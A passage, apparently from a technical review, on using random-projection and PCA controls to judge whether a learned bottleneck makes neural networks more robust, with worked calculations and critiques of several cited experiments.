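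*An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (Freksen, 2021) outlines the proof. Projecting the points onto *m* random perpendicular directions and multiplying by √(*D*/*m*) preserves their squared length on average. For any one pair, the probability of an error larger than ε falls exponentially as *m* grows, so a large enough *m* makes it at most 1/*n*². There are fewer than *n*²/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one fails is below one half, and a single random projection works for all of them more often than not.

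Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, showed that the minimum number of dimensions needed in general is, up to a constant factor, the smallest of *D*, *n* − 1 and log(2 + ε²*n*)/ε², and that a linear map can achieve it. But Jain's construction adapts the map to the points, whereas a random-projection baseline draws its map independently of them, so the improved bound doesn't automatically apply to the baseline.

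If compression preserves distances, classes that were far apart stay far apart. Kabán and Reeve turn this into a bound on error. In outline, the error of a classifier trained on compressed data is at most slightly more than the sum of the best full-width classifier's error, a term for the complexity of *k*-dimensional classifiers, and a term called compressive distortion. The distortion measures how poorly the best predictor on the compressed data approximates the best full-width predictor. It tends to be small when the classes have a wide margin between them or when most of the variance lies in a few directions.

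The guarantee for distances is weak at small widths. The tail bounds in *High-Dimensional Statistics* show that a random projection to about 280 dimensions is enough to keep all squared distances among 1,000 points within 50% of their true values. Keeping them within 10% takes about 5,700 dimensions, far more than the 512 in network A's layer. At a width of 16, a typical squared distance is off by about 35%. So the lemma gives some reason to expect a random projection to match a learned one at 512 dimensions, as it did in one of the image-classification results described earlier, but much less reason at 16.

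Freksen also contrasts the lemma with PCA, which minimises the average reconstruction error but does not guarantee that the distance between any particular pair of points is preserved. PCA can map two points to the same point if they differ only in a direction it drops.

The lemma applies to noisy points as well as clean ones, so a random projection preserves distances caused by noise along with those caused by signal. Preserving distances therefore doesn't make it robust. In the 64-dimensional example, a random projection to four dimensions almost surely maps the four signal dimensions one-to-one onto its outputs, so a linear readout could undo the distortion and match PCA exactly if there were no noise. But PCA's signal-to-noise ratio is 16 times as high when noise is present, so equal clean accuracy is poor evidence that two bottlenecks will be equally robust.

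### A nuisance axis that defeats PCA

PCA does well in the calculation above because the signal directions have the most variance. When something irrelevant to the task varies more than the signal does, PCA keeps that instead.

In a simple example, a representation has two axes, and a bottleneck can pass on only one number. The first axis has variance 100 and is unrelated to the label, like overall brightness in a task about shape. On the second axis, the two classes have centres at +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around each, so its total variance is 1.25. The values on the first axis and the spread around each centre are Gaussian.

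PCA keeps the first axis, which holds 98.8% of the variance, and the readout is at chance. The label-aligned axis gives an accuracy of Φ(1/0.5), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, or about 98%. An axis at 45 degrees mixes the two equally. The class centres lie at ±1/√2, and the variance around them is (100 + 0.25)/2, so accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{100.25}}\right) \approx 54\%.$$

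In two dimensions, 45 degrees is also the median for a random axis. Only about one random axis in eleven does better than 75%.

A supervised method avoids this problem. Fisher's discriminant criterion scores a direction by the ratio of its variance between classes to its variance within them, so the second axis scores 1/0.25, or 4, and the first scores zero. *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction* (2016) discusses this criterion and also describes PCA as a natural way to filter out noise. Keeping the high-variance directions does filter out noise in one example, but it filters out the signal in the other.

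*A New Reduced-Rank Linear Discriminant Analysis Method and Its Applications* (2015) also warns that the top principal components are not guaranteed to distinguish between classes. *Discriminative Dimension Reduction based on Mutual Information* (2019) gives an example with two classes of 50 points that overlap on the top principal component and separate better on another direction. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) says that preserving structure and separating classes can conflict when the labels don't drive the most prominent structure.

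The gap between clean and noisy accuracy is a misleading score here. Adding independent noise of variance 1 to both axes lowers accuracy on the label-aligned axis from 98% to 81%, while the 45-degree axis stays at about 54% and PCA at 50%. PCA therefore has the smallest gap, even though it is useless as a bottleneck.

The problem also depends on width. With two components, PCA keeps both axes, and a good readout reaches 98% on clean data. In a real layer, several nuisance directions may have higher variance than the useful ones, and a PCA baseline fails if they take up all *k* components. Its failure would show that the useful directions have lower variance than those PCA kept. B must have got the information from somewhere else, most likely training.

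### When the noise is different

The calculation assumed that the noise enters before the bottleneck. If it enters after the bottleneck, it affects only *k* numbers. Suppose the bottleneck projects the signal randomly to four dimensions and then multiplies it by 4, which restores its average length. The signal power is 64, the noise power is 4, and the ratio is 16, the same as for PCA. Without the multiplication, the signal power is only 4 and the ratio is 1. A network can learn this rescaling as it trains.

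Compressed sensing recovers signals from a small number of measurements. *Noise Folding in Compressed Sensing* (Arias-Castro and Eldar, 2011) shows that, for the random measurement schemes common in this field, noise added before compression does as much damage as noise added afterwards with about *D*/*k* times the variance. This is because each compressed value combines noise from all *D* dimensions, including those where the signal is zero.

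Even with noise after the bottleneck, some projections are more informative about a signal than others. *Informative Sensing* (2009) shows that PCA is optimal when the noise is large, and also for Gaussian signals, while random projections are close to optimal for signals with equal variance in every direction. For sparse signals whose variance falls off as a power law, random projections beat PCA only if the signals are extremely sparse, and even then a small amount of noise makes PCA better.

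Correlated noise can remove PCA's advantage or turn it into a disadvantage. If the total noise power stays at 64 but all of it lies in the four signal directions, PCA keeps all the noise along with the signal, and its ratio is 1. If all the noise instead lies in one direction outside the signal, the result depends on the data used to fit PCA. PCA fitted to clean representations drops that direction and removes the noise entirely. PCA fitted to noisy representations ranks it first, because its variance is 64 and each signal direction has only 16. It therefore keeps the noise and three signal directions, for a ratio of 48/64, or 0.75, which is worse than having no bottleneck. *Optimal phase space projection for noise reduction* shows that, for the same clean signal, the best achievable ratio can be much worse with correlated noise than with independent noise.

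An attacker can concentrate a perturbation in the dimensions that PCA keeps. If noise of total power 64 falls evenly on 64 dimensions, the four that PCA keeps receive a power of only 4. An attacker with the same budget can put all 64 into those four, so the gain of *D*/*k* disappears. A random projection may make an attack easier than it is at full width. In the example with class centres at +2 and −2, an attacker has to move a point at one centre by 2 to reach the decision boundary of the best readout, either at full width or after PCA. After a random projection to four dimensions that keeps the average share, a move of 0.5 is enough.

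Projection does block the part of an attack that lies outside its subspace. Pfrommer and colleagues project images onto their top principal components, add Gaussian noise there, and average the classifier's outputs over that noise. If the result provably can't change within a radius *R* in the projected space, then it can't change for any perturbation δ of the original image with

$$\|U^{\mathsf T}\delta\| \le R,$$

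where the columns of *U* are the directions the projection keeps. The size of the perturbation in all other directions doesn't matter. The theorem holds for any set of perpendicular unit directions, including random ones, so this part of the protection is a compression effect. The choice of directions still influences *R*, and a random projection shrinks the distances between classes. Pfrommer and colleagues also note that an earlier defence, which kept only the largest cosine components of an image, failed against attacks designed for it.

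### Predictions for each control

The table applies these results to the five explanations for B's gain over A. The random and PCA controls have the same width as B, and each has a readout fitted to its own output. Removal means bypassing the bottleneck in the trained network, freezing the earlier layers and fitting a new readout to their full-width output.

| Source of the gain | Random projection | PCA | Permutation | Removal after training |
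|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer dimensions | Gain remains | Gain remains | Accuracy at chance | Gain disappears |
| Dropped low-variance directions | Gain disappears | Gain remains | Accuracy at chance | Gain disappears |
| Learned content | Gain disappears | Gain disappears, unless the useful directions also have high variance | Accuracy at chance | Gain disappears, unless earlier layers already isolate the content |
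| Side effect of training | Gain remains only if the control trains the same way | Gain remains only if the control trains the same way | Accuracy at chance | Gain remains if the effect is in the earlier layers |
| Measurement flaw | Gain remains only if the control shares the flaw | Gain remains only if the control shares the flaw | Accuracy at chance | Gain disappears if the bottleneck causes the flaw |

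The permutation column is the same throughout because it covers the case where the readout has no other input and the classes are equally common. In that case, any bottleneck that carries information about the label, learned or not, becomes useless when its values are swapped for those of a different example. Permutation can be more informative when the readout has a second input path, because accuracy then falls only as far as the readout depends on the bottleneck.

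A random projection plausibly keeps a gain that comes from having fewer dimensions if the noise enters after the bottleneck or the full-width readout overfits. The same prediction doesn't follow for independent noise that enters before the bottleneck, because the random projection leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. If a random control matches B in that case, the most likely reasons are that the full-width readout had poor weights or that the layers before the projection adapted to it during training.

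If the gain disappears with a random projection but remains with PCA, this suggests that it comes from dropping low-variance directions. If it disappears with both, the gain could still come from the learned content, a side effect of training, or a measurement flaw, and the next control to run is one that also trains with B's extra loss.

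## Experiments that replace the learned bottleneck with a random projection

Theory predicts that a random projection of frozen features will not change the signal-to-noise ratio when noise enters before the bottleneck. Testing this requires some care because a random projection can do badly if its scale is wrong and do well if the layers before it keep training.

### Building the control

To replace a bottleneck that maps *D* numbers to *k*, a researcher fills a *D* × *k* matrix *G* with independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The columns of *G* are not exactly perpendicular and do not have unit length, so the researcher computes the QR decomposition *G* = *QR*, where the columns of *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors and *R* is triangular. The control then replaces each representation *z* with *Q*<sup>T</sup>*z*. Because the Gaussian has no preferred direction, the subspace spanned by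 the columns of *Q* is equally likely to have any orientation.

The choice of algorithm for making the columns perpendicular seems to matter little. *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* compared QR with two alternatives on a simulated humanoid, at a width of 18, and the learning curves were similar.

The next step is to match the scale of B's output. A projection from 512 numbers to 16 keeps 1/32 of the squared length on average, so a typical output is about 18% as long as the input. Multiplying all outputs by one constant, chosen on training data, gives them the same average squared length as B's. This matters if the noise enters after the bottleneck or if the readout's training penalises large weights, since multiplying the features by *c* has the same effect as dividing a squared-weight penalty by *c*².

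Finally, the researcher fits a new readout to the control's output and tunes it as much as B's. *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* instead gave every agent the settings that worked best without a bottleneck, which probably put its projections at a slight disadvantage.

### Draws and seeds

A single random projection may be lucky or unlucky, so the researcher repeats the procedure with new matrices. Training adds separate variation, because the random seed sets the readout's starting weights and the order of the data. If scores vary across draws with variance σ<sub>d</sub>² and across seeds with variance σ<sub>s</sub>², the average over *M* draws with *S* seeds each has variance

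$$\frac{\sigma_d^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{MS}.$$

Running more seeds on the same random matrix reduces the error from variation across seeds, but not the error from the choice of matrix. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 points across matrices and 2 points across seeds, and the budget allows 20 training runs. Twenty matrices with one seed each give a standard error of 0.8 points. Twenty seeds on one matrix give 3.0 points, but the researcher would see only the variation across seeds and report about 0.4. It is therefore better to draw a new matrix for every seed. *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* ran 10 seeds for each configuration and describes sampling the matrix once and holding it fixed during training, but it is unclear from this description whether all ten seeds shared the same matrix.

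The number of random projections needed depends on the claim. If results have a standard deviation of 3 points across draws, a researcher needs nine draws to estimate the average compression effect with a standard error of 1 point, and 36 draws for a standard error of half a point. The estimate of that standard deviation is also uncertain, by about 35% with five draws and 16% with twenty.

To claim instead that B's projection is better than random projections generally are, the researcher compares B with the full distribution of random draws, not just their average. If B's projection were no different from a random one, it would beat all of 20 draws with probability 1/21, about 4.8%. Lowering that probability to 1% takes 99 draws. With frozen features and a linear readout, these draws take little compute because the best readout has an exact solution that doesn't depend on a training seed.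 B needs several training runs if the claim is about its method rather than one trained network.

### A learned projection that behaves like a random one

Kitessa and Zhao asked whether the last linear layer of CLIP, an image encoder, loses information about coarse or fine detail beyond what compression alone would lose. That layer maps 1,024 numbers to 768 in the larger model they studied and 768 to 512 in the smaller one. They divided each image's spatial frequencies into 12 bands, from broad shapes to fine texture, and used linear regression to predict each band's share of the image's energy from the representation. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the true shares. They used 10,000 images from each of two datasets, froze all of CLIP's weights, and averaged the random-projection baseline over 20 projections.

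The learned layer hardly changed the scores. On ImageNet, the average correlation fell from 0.520 to 0.518 in the larger model and from 0.568 to 0.562 in the smaller one. As a fraction of the score before projection, the drop differed from the random baseline's by at most about 0.035 in any band, and neither drop was consistently larger.

This is reasonable evidence that CLIP's last layer does not single out particular frequencies, but it's not a hard test. Both versions of the layer keep at least two thirds of the dimensions, so neither a learned nor a random map has to lose much. Learned and random maps could still differ a lot at a width of 16. The confidence intervals also leave out variation between draws, because Kitessa and Zhao resampled the test images 1,000 times but kept the readouts fixed and used the average of the 20 draws.

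They also studied DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without text. They compared the average of all the image patch vectors with the network's single summary vector. Both have 768 dimensions, so there was no reduction in width to match, and they used random rotations of the full space as the baseline. The average correlation fell from 0.595 to 0.508 on ImageNet, and they report losses beyond the baseline of roughly 10% to 22%, depending on the band.

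But a rotation can't change the result of their regression. If *Q* is a square rotation, a readout with weights *w* on *z* makes the same predictions as one with weights *Q*<sup>T</sup>*w* on *Q*<sup>T</sup>*z*. The two weight vectors also have the same length, so the penalty is the same. The baseline loss is therefore zero, and subtracting it changes nothing. The loss in DINOv2 is real, since the two representations have equal width, but the control adds no evidence about its cause. A rotation would be informative only with a readout that treats each coordinate separately, such as a decision tree.

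### A retrieval task where random projections fail

Random projections did much worse than the learned projection in *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration*. Each test case has a statement, a trap that changes its meaning with a small edit, such as changing a dose from 500 mg to 5,000 mg, and a paraphrase that keeps its meaning. An encoder turns each text into 1,024 numbers, and the search ranks about 5,900 texts by their similarity to the original statement. The learned projection's training loss has two main terms. One preserves the overall pattern of similarities between texts, and the other pushes the trap further from the statement than the paraphrase is.

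The table gives the percentage of cases, out of about 300 per domain, in which the trap appeared in the top ten results. The random baseline is a single Gaussian draw.

| Domain | Width | No projection | Random | PCA | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 11 | 81.3 | 52.5 | 54.2 | 0 |
| Medical | 32 | 99.7 | 96.0 | 93.7 | 0 |
| Patent | 32 | 99.7 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 0 |
| Financial | 32 | 99.0 | 92.4 | 64.5 | 0 |

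Random compression accounts for 29 of the 81 percentage points by which the learned projection lowers the trap rate in the legal domain, but only 4 of nearly 100 in the medical domain. Most of this difference seems to come from width, since randomly projecting the medical texts to 11 numbers lowers the rate to 70%. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so a trap that starts close to the statement usually stays close. At a width of 11, however, a typical squared distance is off by about 43%, enough to push some traps out of the top ten.

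The same distortion would also push correct paraphrases out of the top ten. The learned projections kept the paraphrase there in 93% to 99% of cases, but the comparison with random and PCA projections covers only traps. A projection that ranked texts at random would score nearly perfectly on traps, because it would almost never put one in the top ten. The 29 points may therefore partly reflect worse retrieval in general. The case for the learned projection is no weaker for this, because it did well on both measures. A gap of 52 points or more is also unlikely to result from chance in a single random draw.

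The paper tests the learned projection on the same cases it was trained on, so it is less clear what the projection has learned. It has 11,264 weights at a width of 11 and 32,768 at a width of 32, which may be enough to separate almost any 300 traps from their paraphrases, regardless of their meaning. Comparing it with the random projection doesn't test this possibility, because the random projection isn't trained.

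To check whether the original projection only memorised its training cases, a researcher could train a second projection on shuffled labels. The researcher would keep the same texts, width, loss and optimiser, but swap the labels "trap" and "paraphrase" in a random half of the training cases. If the second projection fitted its shuffled labels as well as the original fitted the true ones, the zero trap rate would be poor evidence that the original had learned anything general about reversed meaning. The researcher could also test the second projection against the true labels on cases outside the training set, to measure how many traps disappear just from this kind of training.

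The fairer control depends on the claim. The random projection is enough to show that reducing the width does not remove the traps. The shuffled-label control would be fairer for showing that the learned projection detects reversals of meaning, because it also matches the training. The paper's own claim covers only the cases in the training set, so memorisation would not contradict it, because memorised cases are also learned content.

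The paper's transfer experiment gives a partial substitute. When each learned projection was applied to the traps of the other three domains, between 30% and 85% of the traps stayed in the top ten. A random projection of the same width left more traps there in all 12 combinations, by 21 points on average. So training on a different domain removes many more traps than random compression does. This could be because the domains share structure or because this kind of training disturbs near-copies in general, and a test with shuffled labels would help to tell which. A test with reworded legal queries suggests that the projection did not just memorise exact inputs. The trap reached the top ten in only one of 194 cases, although the rewording was mild and the correct paraphrase appeared in only 79% of them.

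### Random directions inside a trained network

In *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) inserted random directions into a trained network without retraining the later layers. Their networks predict how reducing the activity of one gene changes the activity of others. An encoder represents 64 untreated cells, and a decoder with eight attention layers predicts the state of those cells after the reduction. Accuracy is the correlation between predicted and observed changes across genes.

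The first attention layer outputs 328 numbers for each cell. Zhang and colleagues projected this output onto a few directions and then rescaled each cell's vector to its original length. With a single direction, all the vectors lie on one line, so each cell keeps only its original length and a plus or minus sign. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a percentage of the unaltered network's accuracy, for two encoders across four human cell lines. The top direction is the one that holds most of the layer's output for the gene in question.

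| Encoder | Top direction, first layer | Random direction, first layer | Random direction, later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-600M | 96 to 102 | −4 to 4 | 94 to 103 |
| Tahoe-x1 | 97 to 103 | 33 to 52 | 76 to 104 |

Random replacement does most of its damage in the first layer. If it were destructive in itself, it would do similar damage in every layer, so the results from the later layers are a useful check on the method.

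Restoring the length, however, gives the later layers an essentially arbitrary signal at full strength. A random direction in 328 dimensions keeps 1/328 of the squared length on average, so the correction stretches what remains about 18-fold. With Tahoe-x1, setting the first layer's output to zero removed 33% to 40% of the accuracy on three of the cell lines, while using the random direction removed 48% to 62% on the same three. Some of the loss with the random direction therefore comes from the misleading signal, not just from removing the original one.

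Zhang and colleagues also used two versions of the random control. When they compared larger numbers of directions, they drew from all 328 dimensions for SE-600M and for a third encoder, scGPT. For Tahoe-x1, and for every random result in the table, they drew only from directions perpendicular to the top 32. On average, 32 directions drawn from the whole space keep about 10% of the squared length of any signal in the top directions, while 32 drawn from the restricted space keep none. The restricted version therefore tests whether the network works without its leading directions, which is a harsher test than random compression. This means the results for different encoders aren't directly comparable.

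In both versions, 32 or fewer directions estimated from training data preserved accuracy, while the same number of random directions did not. This is good evidence that the trained decoder relies on the estimated directions, but weaker evidence that the task requires them, because a decoder trained from the start on random directions might have learned to use those instead.

### Equivalence margins

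The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that a random projection does as well as a learned one, because with few draws or test cases even a large difference can fail to reach significance. The usual remedy is to choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference that is too small to matter, and to call two results equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies within that margin.

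Suppose the equivalence margin is 2 points. If B beats the random projection by 1 point with an interval from −4 to 6, the difference isn't significant, but the results haven't been shown to be equivalent either. If the interval runs from 0.2 to 1.8, the difference is significant, but the results are still equivalent for practical purposes.

Zhang and colleagues set their margin at 0.02 on the correlation scale because rerunning an unaltered decoder, with different sampled cells or with weights saved at a different training step, changed its average accuracy by up to about that much. They called *k* directions sufficient only if the 95% interval for the difference from the unaltered decoder was within ±0.02 and the interval for the advantage over random directions was entirely above 0.02.

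Variation between reruns is a sensible minimum for a margin, but a difference of that size may still matter. The unaltered decoders averaged between about 0.20 and 0.55, so 0.02 is 10% of the lowest score and less than 4% of the highest. In a robustness experiment, it is natural to compare the margin with B's gain over A. If that gain is 3 points, then with a margin of 2 points a random projection could count as equal to B while recovering only a third of the gain. Averaging over more runs reduces the noise and allows a smaller margin.

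The interval also depends on what the researcher resamples. When Zhang and colleagues resampled whole gene families instead of individual genes, their intervals became roughly twice as wide, because related genes tend to give similar results.

### Tasks that many subspaces can solve

Random selection can work well even when the earlier layers can't adapt to it. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) took frozen image networks, kept only a random subset of the neurons in the last layer before the output, and trained a linear readout on that subset for a new task. Choosing neurons at random is a special case of random projection in which each direction is a single neuron's axis.

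A random 20% of the neurons in a ResNet-50 layer gave CIFAR-10 accuracy within 5% of that of the whole layer, and results varied little across five random picks. For large enough *k*, *k* random neurons also did about as well as the top *k* principal components. This is probably because the layer spreads the same information over many neurons, so most large subsets contain enough of it.

The number of neurons needed depends heavily on the task. Nanda and colleagues measured how much of the layer they could discard while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy. For the same ResNet-50, with 2,048 neurons, they could discard 90% of the layer on CIFAR-10 but only 20% on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. About 205 random neurons were therefore enough for CIFAR-10, while the flower dataset required about 1,640. This criterion is loose compared with a 2-point margin, since a readout with 81% accuracy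 would match a full layer with 90%. They also found that using fewer neurons can widen the differences in accuracy between classes, which an average can hide.

They found more of this redundancy in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks than in an ordinary one. The results show that a random control for a bottleneck in a wide, redundant layer may have high clean accuracy without any adaptation. The experiments measured accuracy on new tasks, so they do not show whether the random subsets kept the network's robustness.

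In the retrieval task, by contrast, the useful information is a small difference between two nearly identical texts. Random directions can easily preserve large differences between classes of images, but they isolate such a small difference poorly. A learned bottleneck can therefore improve more on a random one when the relevant signal is small and lies in a few specific directions.

### When the layers before the projection learn

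Fixed random projections also performed well in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, which measured the ordinary performance of reinforcement-learning agents. The table gives two bottleneck widths for each task. The larger width was enough for agents to perform about as well as an agent without a bottleneck, but the smaller was not.

| Task | Full width | Too narrow | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
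| Double Dunk (Atari) | 512 | 1 | 2 |
| Battle Zone (Atari) | 512 | 4 | 8 |
| Phoenix (Atari) | 512 | 8 | 128 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 256 | 2 | 6 |
| Humanoid (simulated body) | 256 | 6 | 18 |

The paper describes performance above the threshold as statistically indistinguishable from the baseline, which is a weaker finding than equivalence within a margin. On some tasks, performance levelled off near the lower end of the baseline's interval.

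Trainable projections did slightly better than fixed ones on the humanoid at small widths and about the same at large widths. On Phoenix, they were unstable at larger widths and sometimes failed completely, while the fixed projections kept working.

It would be a mistake to conclude that learned content made no difference in these agents. The projection was random, but the layers before it trained throughout and could adapt to it. If the last of these layers has weights *W* and input φ, the bottleneck outputs *Q*<sup>T</sup>*W*φ. Call the combined map *A* = *Q*<sup>T</sup>*W*. The loss depends on *W* only through *A*, so the gradient for *W* is *Q* times the gradient for *A*. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore changes *A* by

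$$-\eta\, Q^{\mathsf T} Q\, \nabla_A L = -\eta\, \nabla_A L,$$

because *Q*<sup>T</sup>*Q* is the identity matrix. This is the same step that an ordinary trainable layer of width *k* would take. The equality is exact only for plain gradient descent and a linear last layer. Other optimisers, such as Adam, adjust the step for each weight separately, but they can still adapt the layer to the projection.

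The derivation also helps explain why the unnormalised Gaussian map failed on the humanoid. With a Gaussian matrix *G*, the factor *G*<sup>T</sup>*G* does not cancel. For a layer of 256 numbers, it is close to 256 times the identity, so under plain gradient descent the combined map would take steps about 256 times too large. Dividing *G* by 16, the square root of 256, would remove most of the problem.

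In theory, a random projection can match a learned bottleneck's robustness to noise if a trainable layer between the noise and the projection adapts to it. In the earlier 64-dimensional example, the random projection had a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 and PCA had 16. The trainable layer can move the four signal directions into the four that the projection keeps and drop the other 60, which raises the "random" control's ratio to 16 as well. A researcher who overlooked this adaptation would wrongly attribute the gain to compression.

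To avoid this, the researcher freezes the layers before the projection. The remaining options differ in which parts of the network can choose what the readout receives:

| Earlier layers | Fixed random projection | Trained linear projection |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing learns to select | The projection learns to select |
| Trained | The earlier layers learn to select | Both learn to select |

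When the other layers are frozen, the difference between the random and learned projections measures the value of learning the directions, but when those layers are trained, it mostly measures whether training the projection as well helps. Comparing a frozen random control with a B trained end to end mixes the two effects, so a fair comparison also needs a trained projection on the same frozen features.

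Frozen features still reflect what their network learned, so the choice of network matters. Features from A, the network without a bottleneck, are suitable for testing whether compression makes an ordinary network more robust. Features from B's earlier layers reflect training with the bottleneck in place. If a random projection of B's features keeps the robustness gain, the particular directions of B's bottleneck may not matter, but what the earlier layers learned may still contribute to the gain.

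Freezing the earlier layers is sometimes impractical, as in reinforcement learning, where the agent's data change as it learns. Researchers can still check for adaptation by measuring how much of the variance between classes, or between situations that call for different actions, lies in the directions that *Q* keeps. Without adaptation, this share should be close to *k*/*D* on average, or about 3% for 16 directions out of 512. A much larger share across several draws of *Q* would mean that the earlier layers have adapted to the projection.

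## Experiments that replace the learned bottleneck with PCA

A random projection is chosen without using the data, so a learned bottleneck can beat it just by keeping the directions in which the data vary most. PCA also keeps those directions, though it uses no labels and is limited to linear projections. Beating PCA is therefore harder than beating a random projection, but what that result shows depends on how the researcher built the control and where the features came from.

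### Fitting the control

The researcher freezes the layers before the bottleneck and records their output *z* for the training examples. If μ is the mean of those outputs and the columns of *U<sub>k</sub>* are the *k* eigenvectors of their covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalues, the control replaces *z* with

$$U_k^{\mathsf T}(z - \mu).$$

Test examples go through the same μ and *U<sub>k</sub>*, because refitting PCA on noisy test data would let the control adapt to noise that B's training never included. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2026) likewise fit PCA only on the demonstrations they give a robot to learn from, and keep it fixed while the robot acts.

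The number of training examples limits *k*, because *n* examples span at most *n* − 1 directions after centring. Xu and colleagues wanted 64 components per camera, but 27 of the 75 demonstrations in one of their two benchmarks were too short to supply them.

To match B on width, the researcher sets *k* to B's width. Matching on effective dimensionality requires stating which estimate sets *k*, since the participation ratio and a variance threshold can give values that differ by a factor of ten or more. In either case, testing several values of *k* is worthwhile because the result from a single value can be unrepresentative.

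PCA's outputs have unequal variances. The simplest choice is to keep them unequal and multiply all the outputs by one constant, so that their average squared length matches B's. The alternative is whitening, which divides each output by its standard deviation, √λ<sub>i</sub>. Noise that had variance *v* in every direction then has variance *v*/λ<sub>i</sub> on the *i*-th output, so the components with the least signal get the most noise. Standardising the units before PCA is a separate decision, and it changes which directions PCA keeps.

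Finally, the researcher fits a new readout and tunes it as carefully as B's. PCA involves no random draw, so repeated runs need to vary only the readout's seed and, ideally, the sample of training examples.

Setting *k* to the full width *D* is an easy way to test the whole procedure. Without rescaling, PCA then only centres and rotates the representation, so a linear readout with a squared-weight penalty should make exactly the same predictions as it would without PCA, for the reason given earlier for random rotations. If the predictions differ, something other than the choice of directions has changed.

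### Handwritten digits under noise

Katende (2025), in *Interpretive Efficiency*, compared PCA with random projections on 8 × 8 images of handwritten digits. Unlike most studies of these controls, this one measured robustness. Katende fitted a logistic regression readout to 1,294 training images, then added Gaussian noise to the pixels of 503 other images at test time. The experiment has no learned bottleneck, so it compares the two controls with each other and with the full set of 64 pixels. The table gives accuracy in percent.

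| Width | PCA, clean | PCA, noisy | Random, clean | Random, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.5 | 79.3 | 52.6 | 48.0 |
| 8 | 90.2 | 89.5 | 66.9 | 61.7 |
| 16 | 95.0 | 93.9 | 85.6 | 78.9 |
| 32 | 95.8 | 94.5 | 95.2 | 90.7 |
| 64 | 95.7 | 10.1 | 96.8 | 94.4 |
| 64, pixels unchanged | 96.9 | 76.4 | 96.9 | 76.4 |

Up to a width of 32, PCA is always more accurate under noise than the learned bottleneck. Its lead shrinks from 31 points at a width of 4 to about 4 points at 32. At the small widths, much of that lead is also present without noise.

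The row for 32 is the most informative because its two controls have the same width and nearly the same clean accuracy. Noise lowers accuracy by 1.3 points with PCA and by 4.5 points with the random projection, which agrees with the theory for noise that enters before the bottleneck. The evidence is modest, though, since a lead of 3.8 points is only about 19 test images.

### The collapse at 64 components

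With 64 components, PCA's accuracy under noise falls to 10.1%, about chance for ten digits. Lost information can't be the cause, because the images have only 64 pixels and PCA has therefore discarded nothing. Clean accuracy is still 95.7%, and the unchanged pixels, which carry the same information, reach 76.4% under the same noise. Rotation can't be the cause either, since it has no effect on this kind of readout.

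The most likely cause is scaling. Katende standardises the features again after each mapping, which whitens the PCA features. Suppose four components have variances of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.001, and the noise has a variance of 0.01 in every direction. Whitening scales the signal in each component to a variance of 1 and the noise to variances of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 10, so the last component is mostly noise. If a rotation instead mixes the four directions equally, every output has a variance of about 2.8, and standardising leaves a noise variance of only about 0.004 in each.

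The digit images are an extreme case, because three of their 64 pixels are zero in every image. Three of the components therefore have no variance apart from rounding error. If the software divides these components by their standard deviations, it can multiply the test noise by many orders of magnitude, and even a tiny readout weight on one of them would let that noise dominate the output. Clean images would be unaffected, because they have no signal in those directions.

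Scaling could also explain why the unchanged pixels do so much worse under noise than a random map to 64 outputs, which scores 94.4%. Some pixels near the edge are blank in nearly every image, so standardising magnifies any noise in them, whereas a random rotation spreads their small variance over all the outputs. This explanation holds only if the maps act on raw pixels. Katende describes standardising the pixels before the mapping as well as after it, and in that case a random rotation should score about the same as no mapping. Katende doesn't discuss the collapse or list the variances of the components, so whitening remains an inference. Running the 64-component version without the second standardisation would test it.

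Unchanged pixels are a poor baseline for measuring the effect of compression, because the random map to 64 outputs, which compresses nothing, gains 18.0 points over them under noise. PCA with 16 components gains 17.5. Compared with the random map, PCA with 16 or 32 components gains essentially nothing, and the random projections lose more accuracy the narrower they get. The experiment supports PCA over random projections at equal width, but it gives no good evidence that compression itself made the classifier more robust.

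### Camera features for a robot

PCA also beat a random projection in the robot study, which measured task success, not robustness. Xu and colleagues used DINOv2 to turn each camera image into 6,144 numbers, then projected these to at most 64. A frozen model pretrained on tables of numbers then predicted the robot's next movements from the projected features and a single demonstration. The table gives success rates in percent on three groups of simulated tasks, with 450 attempts in each group.

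| Tasks | PCA, 16 | PCA, 32 | PCA, 64 | Random, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 71.8 | 67.3 | 70.2 | 53.6 |
| Spatial relations | 41.6 | 41.3 | 42.2 | 38.9 |
| Goals | 74.7 | 80.9 | 75.6 | 68.2 |
| Average | 62.7 | 63.2 | 62.7 | 53.6 |

The number of PCA components hardly changed the average. The random projection scored 9 points lower, although it was as wide as the widest PCA version and four times as wide as the narrowest. PCA's lead ranged from 16.6 points for objects to 3.3 for spatial relations. A difference of 3.3 points could easily be chance, especially as each group used only nine demonstrations.

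The obvious explanation for the gap is that PCA kept the directions in which the demonstration varied. Another possibility is that the predictor treats each input column as a separate variable, as a decision tree does, and so benefits from PCA's columns being uncorrelated over the demonstration, which those of a random projection usually aren't. Applying a random rotation to the 64 PCA outputs would distinguish the two explanations, because it mixes the columns without losing information. If success stayed near 63%, the choice of directions would explain the gap, and if it fell towards 54%, the alignment of the columns would. Xu and colleagues did not run this control. They also did not train a projection for comparison, so we can't tell from the study how much labels would add.

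### Features that labels have already shaped

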